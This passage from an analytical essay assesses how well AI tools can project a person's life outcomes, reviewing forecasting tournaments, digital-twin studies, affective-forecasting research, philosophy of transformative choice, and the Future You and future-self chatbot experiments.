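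Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64, better than most of the entries. When the organisers removed those answers and retrained two strong models, performance dropped substantially. A projection tool can ask such questions, which gives it an advantage over a government office with far more records.

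More advanced methods did not help. A version of life2vec and a language model trained on written-out life histories both scored 0.57 on the official records, slightly below an established method based on decision trees. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a language model trained on long-running surveys. It correctly predicted both the next event in a person's life and the age at which it would happen 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the best alternative tested. But this result covers only the next event, and accuracy was lower for people in their twenties, when many of the largest decisions come up.

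All these studies predict what people will choose as well as what will happen to them. A projection tool doesn't need to predict the choice, so its task is easier than PreFer's in one respect. But its projections are harder to check, because the user will live through only one of the options.

### Forecasting public events

AI has made much faster progress at forecasting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer of 2026. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points,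 so the choice of system also mattered a great deal.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest, open to people and machines, with about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, humans came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI won the summer contest, the first AI to do so. Luck plays a large part in a contest of fifty questions, but it does not fully explain the result. AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August, while the contest was still running, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with Preseen.

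Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems had likely matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this and adds that the company has not found language models equal to its own superforecasters in client work. Good Judgment sells those superforecasters' services, and its remark that the professionals on Metaculus lead by a large margin is out of date given later results there. But it is right that the questions are all short-term.

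### From next month's news to one person's life

Developers of tools that forecast public events learn quickly how accurate their forecasts are. In the spring tournament, Metaculus scored 297 questions, all settled between January and May 2026, so developers can see which methods worked and improve them for the next round. If a tool launched today predicts what a thirty-four-year-old will live on at sixty-five, its developers won't learn until the 2050s whether it was right.

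Researchers could test a projection tool on the past by giving it people's circumstances in 1996 and comparing its projections with how they were living in 2026. This is worth doing, but a language model's training data includes accounts of the financial crisis and the pandemic, and it would have to make its projections without using that information. Success would also show only that the tool could have predicted those thirty years.

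Predicting a person's future is also difficult because some of the relevant facts are private. An AI predicting an election can read thousands of articles and polls, but nobody has published anything about how the warehouse worker copes with night shifts or whether their partner would move house. The worker may know some of this and can supply it, as the Dutch survey respondents did with their plans for children, but other facts will emerge only after the course has begun.

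The risk of disruption also accumulates over time. Suppose each year brings a 5% risk of an unforeseeable event, such as an illness or a redundancy, that disrupts a career. The chance of avoiding one is 95% over one year, 77% over five years and 21% over thirty. A forecaster could therefore be excellent over three months but of little use over thirty years.

Finally, most tournament questions are about what will happen, whereas a projection is about what would happen if the user took an option. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, what follows?" than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best humans. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy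 game, for causal questions because, unlike with a real career, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

Alexander also points out that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving, within the year, one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and it did. Such errors affect career forecasts directly, because what nurses or warehouse workers will earn in 2045 depends partly on how much of their work machines will be doing by then.

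### Simulated people

Some researchers try to predict individuals by building a simulation of each one, often called a digital twin. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When those people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 81% of the time. The study's headline result of 85% is the 69% divided by the 81%.

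Simulations based on two-hour interviews scored 85%, compared with 71% for simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and political views. People of the same background share many survey answers, so the 85% overstates how much the interviews added about each person.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a tougher test. The researchers built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2. Even after correcting for any consistent bias, a twin's answers would typically account for about 4% of the differences between people (0.2 squared is 0.04).

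Companies are building simulations of people anyway. Park co-founded Simile, which raised $100 million in early 2026 to sell simulations of how customers and other groups would respond to a decision. Aaru, founded in 2024, simulates whole populations. In a test with the consultancy EY, it recreated a survey of wealthy investors, and its results had a median correlation of about 0.9 with the actual survey's.

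An accurate prediction about a group can help a bank plan a new product and still be of no use to any one investor. Suppose 60% of customers would buy something. A simulation that picks 60% of its simulated customers at random as buyers gets the total exactly right, but it is right about a given customer only 52% of the time. This is enough for a firm that needs the total, but not for a person choosing between two jobs, who needs a prediction about themselves.

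Another company, millionways, does sell predictions about individuals. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) describes the company's model, Thorsten-4, which builds profiles from interviews, emails and calls. The company claims the model is 90% accurate. The article compares it with an older method, counting types of words, which explained about 5% of the variation in personality in a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people. Thorsten-4 may be much better than word counts, but to judge the 90% figure, a buyer would need to know what the model was predicting and how often a simple guess would have been right.

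So far, researchers have validated simulated people mainly against real people's survey answers, along with some personality tests and economic games, all completed within weeks. Nobody has shown that a simulation can predict how someone would be living ten years after taking a job. The MIT Media Lab's portraits of users aged by thirty years go well beyond what these tests cover.

### Which errors better models could remove

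Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out why predictions about them had gone wrong. They separate learning error, which more data or a better method would reduce, from irreducible error, which would remain however well a model used the information it had. For example, a model using data that ended when a child was nine could not account for a parent's death when the child was twelve. It also could not account for a neighbour's help if no survey had asked about it, although a new survey question could fill that gap.

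In PreFer, accuracy levelled off at about 100,000 people in the official records and about 1,000 in the survey, which suggests that more data of the same type would add little. Combining the best models did not help either. All five of the top models built on official records missed the same 21% of new parents. New information did help. When the organisers added predictions from the official records to the survey model, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data.

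Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any model could have achieved. They simulated a population in which everyone's plans were known and never changed, and chance affected only how long conception took, whether the pregnancy lasted, and whether contraception failed. A model that knew the plans scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated survey, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76. Better information could close some of that gap, but the simulation left out break-ups, lost jobs and changes of mind, so the highest achievable score is probably lower than the simulation suggests.

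Whether an error is due to chance also depends on what data a tool could realistically have. Some of the biological variation in the simulation might be predictable from monthly measurements inside the body, which no projection tool will have.

### Pensions, treatments, careers and relationships

A projection can be useful even when its R² is low. Suppose a common drug lowers the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 10% to 7%, and half of a group take it. Whether someone took the drug would explain only about 0.3% of the variance in who has a heart attack. But if trials in tens of thousands of patients have established the two risks, a person deciding whether to take the drug has most of the information they need. The tool can give them reliable odds for each option, though it can't predict whether they will be one of the three in a hundred who benefit.

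Projection tools are well suited to common treatments because many similar people have already faced the same choice, often in randomised trials, and the results were known within a few years. There is much less evidence about rare diseases and about patients with several conditions at once.

A pension's final value is uncertain, but comparisons between options are often reliable. Someone who saves 300 a month will end up with 50% more than someone who saves 200 in the same fund, whether the fund earns 3% or 5%, because both savers get the same return. An employer's matching contribution is worth having at almost any rate of return. Comparisons are less reliable when the options carry different risks, as shares and bonds do, or when the answer depends on how long the person will live.

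For the warehouse worker considering nursing, a tool could give the cost of the course, the share of students who finish and the current pay scale with reasonable confidence. It would be much less reliable about earnings at forty-five, which depend on future employers, health, family and technology. These factors may affect nursing and warehouse work quite differently, so comparing the two careers cancels out little of the uncertainty, unlike comparing two levels of saving.

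Relationships are probably the hardest to predict. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 studies of more than 11,000 couples. People's reports about their relationship explained up to 45% of the variance in how satisfied they were at the time, but only up to 18% by the end of the study. No combination of measures could predict whose relationship would get better or worse. Someone who asks whether to stay or leave wants to know how the relationship will change and what life would be like alone or with someone else, and the tool would have even less information about that other life.

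## Judging what an outcome would be like to live with

Even if a projection tool correctly predicted that the warehouse worker would qualify as a nurse, earn 6,000 a year more and work six nights a month, the worker might still not know whether to train, because that depends on what those changes would be like to live with. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings "affective forecasting". As *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* (2020) notes, people can usually tell whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant. They are worse at judging how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

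### How people misjudge their future feelings

People often focus too much on whatever makes an option different. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives, on a scale from −5 to +5. Others rated the life of a student with their own values and interests at one of the other universities. After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, Californians rated their own lives only 0.01 points higher than Midwesterners did. But among students rating someone else's life, Midwesterners expected a gap of 0.57 points in California's favour, and Californians expected 0.64.

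The students were right that Californians enjoy their weather more, and actual satisfaction with winter weather differed by four points. But they were wrong to think this would matter much to someone's satisfaction with life as a whole. When people compare two places, they think about what differs between them, but when they live in one, they mostly think about other things. The study didn't follow anyone who moved, so it doesn't measure the effect of moving. Still, the finding is a warning to designers, because the obvious way to compare two options is to list their differences, which could lead users to make the same mistake.

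People also underestimate how well they will adapt. In *Immune neglect* (1998), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a break-up, a failed bid for tenure or a rejection by an employer. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, explain that people do not foresee how making sense of an event will speed their recovery from it.

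A third error, which economists call projection bias, is when people assume they will want later what they want now. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, and those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick an unhealthy one. Similarly, someone who looks up nursing courses after a terrible shift may be judging the next thirty years by how they feel that evening.

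Psychologists disagree about how large these errors are. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that many studies ask people to predict one thing and then measure another. Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, they had students predict how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. After he won, they asked half the students how happy they were in general and the other half how happy they were about the result. Among students asked the general question, supporters of both candidates had predicted stronger reactions than they reported. Among those asked about the result, Obama's opponents had predicted accurately and his supporters were slightly happier than they had expected.

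Predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with feelings about the result and 0.30 with happiness in general. The first correlation is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it seems, because it pools supporters of both candidates, and everyone knew which result would please them. But in a follow-up, Levine and colleagues found better evidence that the wording of the question matters. At least three quarters of students asked how happy they would be "in general" after an election thought the question was about how they would feel when they thought about the result.

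Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias was real and criticised how their opponents had selected and classified earlier studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered with another experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). People's predictions of how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death averaged 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings straight afterwards averaged 4.3, which was not significantly lower. Readers who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9.

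Both sides accept that people overestimate how much one event will affect their general happiness. The dispute matters for projection tools because it shows that "how would I feel about it?" can mean how someone would feel when thinking about the outcome or how they would feel day to day. The worker may be proud of being a nurse whenever the subject comes up, yet feel little different on an ordinary Tuesday. A tool should include a separate question for each meaning and show which one its prediction answers.

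### Asking people who already live with it

People who have already made a choice do not have to imagine the result. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues tested how much their reports help others predict it. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, 25 of them saw either the man's photograph and a profile he had written or only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and predicted how much they would enjoy theirs. They then received the other information too, so all of them had both kinds before the date. The women who had relied on another woman's report made errors half as large as those who had relied on the photograph and profile.

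In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal which of three personality types they were. All were then told they were the least flattering type. Students who knew only how one other student had reacted made 63% smaller errors in predicting how they would feel than students who had read full descriptions of the types. People did not expect another person's reaction to be the better guide. After their dates in the first experiment, 75% of the women thought the profile would have given them the more accurate prediction.

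Both experiments involved students at one university and feelings that lasted minutes, and the first was very small. A stranger's report works well when people react alike. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*, Gilbert predicts that two people who ranked every possible human experience would agree almost completely. He may be right, but most of the agreement would be about choices nobody needs help with, such as whether to spend a weekend in Paris or be hit with a plank. People turn to a tool when the options are closer in appeal, and individual tastes matter more in those choices.

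Collecting many reports helps only up to a point. Suppose people's enjoyment of a job, on a 100-point scale, typically differs from the average by 15 points. One stranger's report would typically differ from the user's own enjoyment by about 21 points, because both the stranger and the user differ from the average. The average of a thousand reports would be off by about 15, and adding more would not improve on that. A user whose own guess would be off by 25 points should prefer even a single report, but one who has worked as a care assistant and would be off by only 10 should trust their own judgement.

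Written accounts can help people learn from others whose tastes differ from their own. *Word-of-mouth and the forecasting of consumption enjoyment* (He and Bond, 2013) reports four experiments on reviews, which found that numerical ratings became much less useful when the reviewer's preferences differed from the reader's, while written comments lost little of their value. In the paper's example, a reviewer loves an apartment complex for its swimming pool. A reader who does not swim can discount the praise after reading the comment, but would have no reason to discount a five-star rating alone. When the reviewer and reader had similar tastes, the rating alone was often the better guide. A language model could read thousands of nurses' accounts of their work and pick out why some disliked it, so that users could check whether those reasons apply to them.

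Users may not give enough weight to reports from people living with an outcome. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, asked people to imagine having kidney disease and predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Real patients averaged 6.5, close to respondents' own current happiness, 6.8. People who saw only the patients' average predicted that they would be less happy than the patients were. Those who also read a description of dialysis predicted still lower happiness, and those who read only the description gave the lowest predictions. None of these people developed the disease, so the patients' average is only an estimate of how they would have felt.

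In further studies, Walsh and Ayton used an invented illness, piciloma, so that nobody could have prior beliefs about it. People still adjusted the patients' reports towards the middle of the scale, and an average from 1,000 patients influenced them no more than an average from ten. A tool that advertises its large sample may therefore fail to persuade people who think of themselves as exceptions. Showing the reports before the description might work better. Yaniv (2012) found that people used others' opinions more accurately when they had not yet formed their own, though they felt less confident.

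As with earnings, the reports have to include people who left nursing. Those who chose it may have expected to like it more than the warehouse worker would. What people value may also change over ten years of nursing, partly because of the job.

### When a choice changes what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some decisions this problem is fundamental. Her best-known example is having a child. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) sets out the argument in terms of expected value, the standard theory of rational choice. For each option, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Part of the value of being a parent is what it is like to live as one. Paul holds that people can learn this only by becoming parents,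 so someone without children cannot put a value on it. The calculation needs that value, so it cannot show that either having a child or remaining childless is rational.

Parenthood may also change what a person cares about. Someone who loves going out may come to prefer staying in with the family. Even if they knew exactly how their present and future selves would feel, the theory has no rule for deciding whose preferences should count.

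Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, replied to the first problem in 2015 by arguing that not knowing a value is no worse than not knowing anything else. Someone who is unsure how much they would like being a parent can assign probabilities to liking it a lot, a little or not at all. If they think there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be 30 points better than their present life and a 40% chance that it would be 20 points worse, its expected value is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 points above their present life.

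The probabilities could come from the reports of parents who were once in a similar position. Research on affective forecasting strengthens this reply because it suggests that imagination is an unreliable guide even to ordinary events, so people who can't imagine parenthood may be missing less than Paul assumes. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* proposes measuring subjective values as happiness, which would let researchers test how well people foresee what parenthood is like.

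Paul objects that someone who decides this way treats an intimate choice as an outsider would, by relying on what the average person in some group got out of it. That is a real drawback for people who want to make such choices from their own point of view, but it doesn't show that the decision is irrational. People accept a surgeon's figures about other patients when deciding whether to have an operation, and few think this makes the choice less their own.

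For the second problem, Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's selves at different times somewhat like members of a group. Each self has its own values, and the person ranks options by a weighted average of how good each would be for the selves who would exist if they took it. Suppose a childless person would now rate life with a child at 4 out of 10 and life without one at 7. If they had the child, their later self would rate that life at 8. If they did not, their later self would rate life without a child at 6. With a weight of w on the present self and 1 − w on the later one:

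With a child: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w
Without a child: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w

Having the child scores higher if the present self gets less than 40% of the weight. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to set the weights. Some limits seem necessary, because if later selves got nearly all the weight, a person would have reason to take a drug that made them delighted with a miserable life. The method also assumes that a score of 8 means the same to both selves, which is hard to check.

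### What AI can add to easy, hard and transformative choices

Villiger divides decisions into three types and asks what AI could add to each, assuming that it draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist. In an easy choice, a person could in principle rank the options without help. AI makes this faster and more accurate by finding more options and giving better probabilities. Searching takes time and effort, so it can be rational to choose from a good list without looking at every option.

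In a hard choice, a person knows the options well and still finds that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Villiger's example is the choice between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". A small bonus helps to distinguish parity from equality. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra 500 a year for the physician would make that career the better option, but most people torn between them wouldn't find that it did.

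Chang thinks people can resolve such choices by committing to a feature of one option, for example by deciding to be someone who takes responsibility for others' health. Villiger thinks talking to an AI can help a person find a reason to commit, as long as they recognise the reason as their own and do not adopt it just because the AI suggested it. A tool that always ranks one option best would hide from users that they had a commitment to make.

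Villiger concludes that AI cannot enable people to make transformative choices rationally. One argument is that decision theory measures value on a scale with no fixed zero or unit, so one person's report that parenthood was worth 70 means nothing to another unless two outcomes have known values on both people's scales, much as the freezing and boiling points of water link Celsius to Fahrenheit. Villiger sees no such outcomes. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently.

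These are reasons to expect imprecise predictions, but Villiger's own account of rational choice allows for approximation and mistaken beliefs. Under that account, a diner who has never had an allergic reaction to shellfish can also judge how bad one would be from other people's descriptions. Parenthood is much further from most people's experience than an allergic reaction, so descriptions of it should count for less, though they may still count for something.

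Villiger also argues that a personalised prediction would not rest on the user's own values. A system might note how often someone watches baby videos, but it could predict how they would value parenthood only by assuming that people who watch more of them tend to enjoy parenthood more. This is correct, but any prediction about something that has not yet happened to a person relies on some such generalisation. The user needs to know how far off the prediction is likely to be. Researchers could find out by asking people to predict their satisfaction before they have children, then checking whether those predictions or the reports of similar parents came closer to their actual satisfaction afterwards.

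The argument about whose preferences should count is much harder to answer, because how much weight to give the present self is a question about values that data cannot settle. In the earlier example, AI could at best supply the four ratings and calculate that the answer changes at 40%. But some transformative choices don't depend on the weights. If the same person already rated life with a child at 8, having one would come out ahead at any weight. So Villiger is right that AI cannot remove the difficulty in general, but wrong to conclude that it never helps. It can show some people that their best choice is the same at any weight, and show others the weight at which it changes.

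Some designers hope simulated future selves, such as the MIT Media Lab's aged portraits, will make an unfamiliar life easier to grasp. Villiger doubts that talking to a simulated parent would be better than talking to a real parent who used to be much like the user. The real parent has the advantage of having raised a child.

### Four ways for a tool to handle value

The simplest way for a tool to judge what an outcome would be like for a user is to ask them. Users know things about themselves that no database holds, and their answers can cover values that have little to do with feeling happy, such as keeping a promise to a parent. But their answers also depend on the order of the questions. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question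 came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. If a tool asks about night shifts just before it asks what matters in a job, users will probably say that evenings matter a great deal.

A tool could instead infer values from behaviour, as streaming services do when they recommend films. This takes no effort from the user and works well when someone has made many similar choices. It works badly for careers, because most people have made few career choices and may have made those for lack of a better option. Behaviour also reflects present bias, so someone who has put off applying for three years looks uninterested. As Villiger points out, a recommender can also become more accurate by changing people's tastes. If it keeps suggesting the same type of film, users may come to like it.

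Predicting later satisfaction avoids some of these problems. The tool would learn from people who chose an option and reported years later how it had turned out, so its predictions would account for adaptation. But satisfied people may have lowered their expectations, and people who adapt well to a bad job have still lost something. The method also gives most of the weight to the later self. Developers build in the same weighting when they train a model on delayed endorsement, which is a user's judgement once the results are known. Whether later approval is the right standard for a person's real interest is a separate dispute.

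The last approach is to show several measures without combining them. This takes more work from users, who may want a single score. But a single score can hide how much it depends on the weights, as in this comparison between nursing and a promotion to team leader at the warehouse. Each measure runs from 0 to 10.

| | Pay | Evenings at home | Interest of the work | Score with weights 40/20/40 | Score with weights 40/40/20 |
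|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Team leader | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Both sets of weights are reasonable, and pay counts for 40% of the total in each. Nursing ranks higher if interest counts for twice as much as evenings, and the team leader's job ranks higher if evenings count for twice as much as interest. The ranking changes when evenings reach about 31% of the total. The worker might give evenings more weight than that now, with a small child at home, and much less in ten years. A tool that showed the three measures and the 31% threshold would let the worker think about that change directly. It should calculate a total only if the worker has set the weights, and should make them easy to alter.

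## Choosing which options to show and how to show them

The comparison between nursing and the team leader's job left out every other job the warehouse worker might do. A projection tool's designer has to decide how the tool picks options and whether to show each one as a few numbers, a range, a story or a conversation with an older version of the user. The most direct evidence on both points comes from the MIT Media Lab's experiment with simulated future selves, which built on earlier research on aged portraits.

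### From aged portraits to a chatbot

A correct projection does little for people who don't care about the future self it describes. Psychologists use the term "future self-continuity" for how connected people feel to their future selves. They usually measure it by asking people how similar their future self seems to them, how vividly they can picture it and how much they like it. People with high scores tend to save more and do better in their studies, but these correlations don't show that strengthening the connection would make anyone save more.

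Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues tested that in *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011). In one experiment, people wearing virtual reality headsets saw a digital likeness of themselves in a virtual mirror, either at their present age or aged to about seventy. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among four uses. Those who saw the older face put an average of $172 into retirement savings, compared with $80 for the others.

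In *Saving for retirement*, Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) tested aged portraits with real money on 48,853 people in Mexico with retirement accounts. Over one month, half got eight messages inviting them to take a selfie and see it aged by about twenty years. Below the aged face was a question about how much they wanted to save for this person to live well. The other half got ordinary reminders to save. In the portrait group, 28% took a selfie and 412 people (1.7%) made a one-time contribution, compared with 355 (1.5%) in the other group.

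Robalino and colleagues report this as a 16% increase, or about two extra savers per thousand people. The increase was statistically significant, but one-time contributions were not among the main outcomes the researchers had announced in advance. Neither of those outcomes, signing up for regular deposits and making a voluntary contribution of any kind, changed significantly. The portrait group also paid in about 590,000 pesos more in total, well above the 139,490 pesos that the filter and its web page cost, but the whole difference comes from a few hundred people.

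An aged portrait looks the same whether or not the person saves, so it isn't a projection. If it changes behaviour, it probably does so by making people care more about a future they already know something about. The chatbot in *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) added a life story to the face. People aged 18 to 30 described the turning points in their lives and what they hoped for at sixty. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, turned their answers into a backstory, and they spent ten to thirty minutes chatting with a simulation of themselves at sixty. For someone who hoped to teach biology in Boston, the backstory included a struggling student who went on to pass the class.

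The other participants chatted with an ordinary assistant, filled in the same questionnaire without chatting, or did neither. The table shows average changes on seven-point scales.

| | Future You | Ordinary chatbot | Questionnaire only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 103 | 76 | 92 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
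| Consideration of future consequences | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.19 | +0.04 |

Future You raised future self-continuity more than any of the alternatives, though the questionnaire alone produced about half the gain. The difference in anxiety between Future You and the ordinary chatbot fell just short of statistical significance. Future You had no detectable effect on optimism, self-esteem or how much people considered future consequences, and the last of these is the one that designers of a projection tool would most want to change. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also excluded 56 of 400 recruits for failed attention checks or technical problems. If the groups began at about the same size, most of the people excluded were in the two groups given the long questionnaire, so those who remained in these groups may have been more patient.

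Later studies varied the format. *Future You* (2025) compared text, voice and animated versions among 92 people, and all three raised future self-continuity more than a control condition did. *Possible You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2025) found among 209 people that meeting several future selves widened their sense of what was possible, while meeting one deepened their commitment to it. It is less clear that feeling more connected to a future self leads people to act. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* links follow-through to feeling close to a future self who is different, whereas the original chatbot's largest gain was in how similar people felt to their future selves.

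### One, two or three future selves

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied decisions people were facing rather than their feelings about the future. The 192 participants were aged 18 to 28 and lived in the United States. Each named two options for an important decision in the coming year and said which they were leaning towards. Most of the decisions were about education, careers or moving. One person was choosing between medical school and trading currencies full time.

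The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 37 to 40. One group met a future self who had taken option A, another met one who had taken option B, and a third met both. A fourth met both, plus a future self who had taken an option C invented by the system. The future selves were the talking portraits described earlier, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote what they said. The conversations mostly took 7 to 10 minutes in total. The fifth group, the control, thought the decision over in their usual way and clicked a button when ready to move on.

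Everyone then chose again. In the table, p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the conversations had no effect.

| Futures shown | Outcome | Share | Share in control group | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Changed their choice | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | Chose C, or in the control group something else new | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |
| A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
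| B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |

Among those who met both selves, eight people moved to A and five to B. Seeing only one future seems to have moved people towards it, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

These percentages come from small groups. The first comparison is 13 out of 38 people against 4 out of 37, and the second is 8 out of 40 against 1 out of 37. The p-values reported for both match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests give about 0.03 for each. For the group that met only option A, the published percentages and group sizes imply a one-sided p of about 0.17 instead of 0.068, and the paper gives the control group's rate of moving to B as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. It also reports five such comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would require p below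 0.01. The experiment is good evidence that these conversations can change decisions, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

The conversations had no more effect than private thought on how torn people felt about the decision, how much control they felt they had, or their future self-continuity. The control group's future self-continuity score rose from 3.80 to 4.16, and the score of the group that met only option A rose from 3.74 to 4.10. In the Future You study, people who did neither task showed no change, but nobody had asked them to think about a decision. Someone who wants to feel closer to their future self may get much of the benefit from thinking quietly about a decision for ten minutes.

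Users rated the reasoning in the conversations 5.85 out of 7 and the sense of meaning and purpose 5.70, higher than the realism of the face (5.33) and the emotional content (5.01). UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* gives somewhat different scores and puts visual realism last. On either set of scores, a designer with a small budget should spend it on the content of the conversation before the realism of the face.

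### Why a change of mind is weak evidence

The rate of change can't show whether a tool helps people choose well, because a coin toss between two options would change about half of people's choices, more than any of these conversations did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not measure whether the new choices were better. They recorded people's intentions minutes after the conversation and did not follow up later. People who had changed their minds also reported weaker intentions to carry out their decision.

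Every future in the experiment turned out well. The designers wanted to show the best realistic version of each path, and Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* reports that they left out bad outcomes because imagining them can increase distress. Showing only good outcomes favours the option with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is, even when both options are treated the same way. Suppose a steady job pays 50,000 in a bad case and 70,000 in a good one, while currency trading pays 10,000 four times in five and 150,000 once in five. Trading pays only 38,000 on average, but a user who met the two successful selves would compare 150,000 with 70,000.

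The control group is another weak point. Its members could click through as soon as they liked, so some of the difference may come from spending several minutes on the decision. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, told Science News that he would have liked the control group to talk to another person. He also pointed out that companies can use novelty to lure customers to inferior products. Nobody suggested a third option to the control group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of the avatar, and a written suggestion of "bioengineering professor" might have worked nearly as well.

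Ruth Chang has a more basic objection, which is that no amount of information about the future will settle a choice between two options that are on a par. Her own chatbot, still in development, takes users through hours of exercises, including one on how each option might turn out well or badly.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues posted the paper on 5 December 2025 and revised it three days later. It has since appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 Augmented Humans conference, and the figures for the third option in the Science News report are unchanged. The December version names no funder. Two of its nine authors work at KASIKORN Labs, part of a Thai banking group's technology business. A bank could promote an investment by showing customers a simulated older self who is glad to have bought it, a danger the researchers acknowledge, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

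### How the set of options steers a choice

The system produced option C by finding what options A and B had in common and looking for a related alternative that suited the user's stated values. For someone choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming an engineer who also mentioned a love of teaching, option C might be a bioengineering professor. This is a reasonable idea, but as a projection it lacks the most important number, which is how many of the people who set out to become professors succeed.

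A good extra option can still be worth more than a better prediction. Suppose there is an even chance that nursing would suit the warehouse worker. If it does, training is worth 40 points more than staying, and if it does not, 30 points less. Training now has an expected value of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 5 points. A tool could refine those figures extensively, or it could suggest working as a care assistant for three months first, which would subtract 3 points whatever the worker then chose. If this trial correctly shows whether nursing suits the worker four times in five, and the worker trains only when it suggests that nursing does, the expected value rises to 0.5 × (0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 30) − 3 = 10 points.

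An added option can also change how people see the others. Suppose the tool lists a nursing course near home, the team leader's job, and a second nursing course that is identical except for a much longer journey. Nobody should pick the distant course, but including it can make the nearby one look better. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that an inferior option of this kind can raise the share of people who choose the one it resembles. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found the effect mainly when numbers described the options, as they mostly do in projection tools, and much less when people saw or tasted the real thing.

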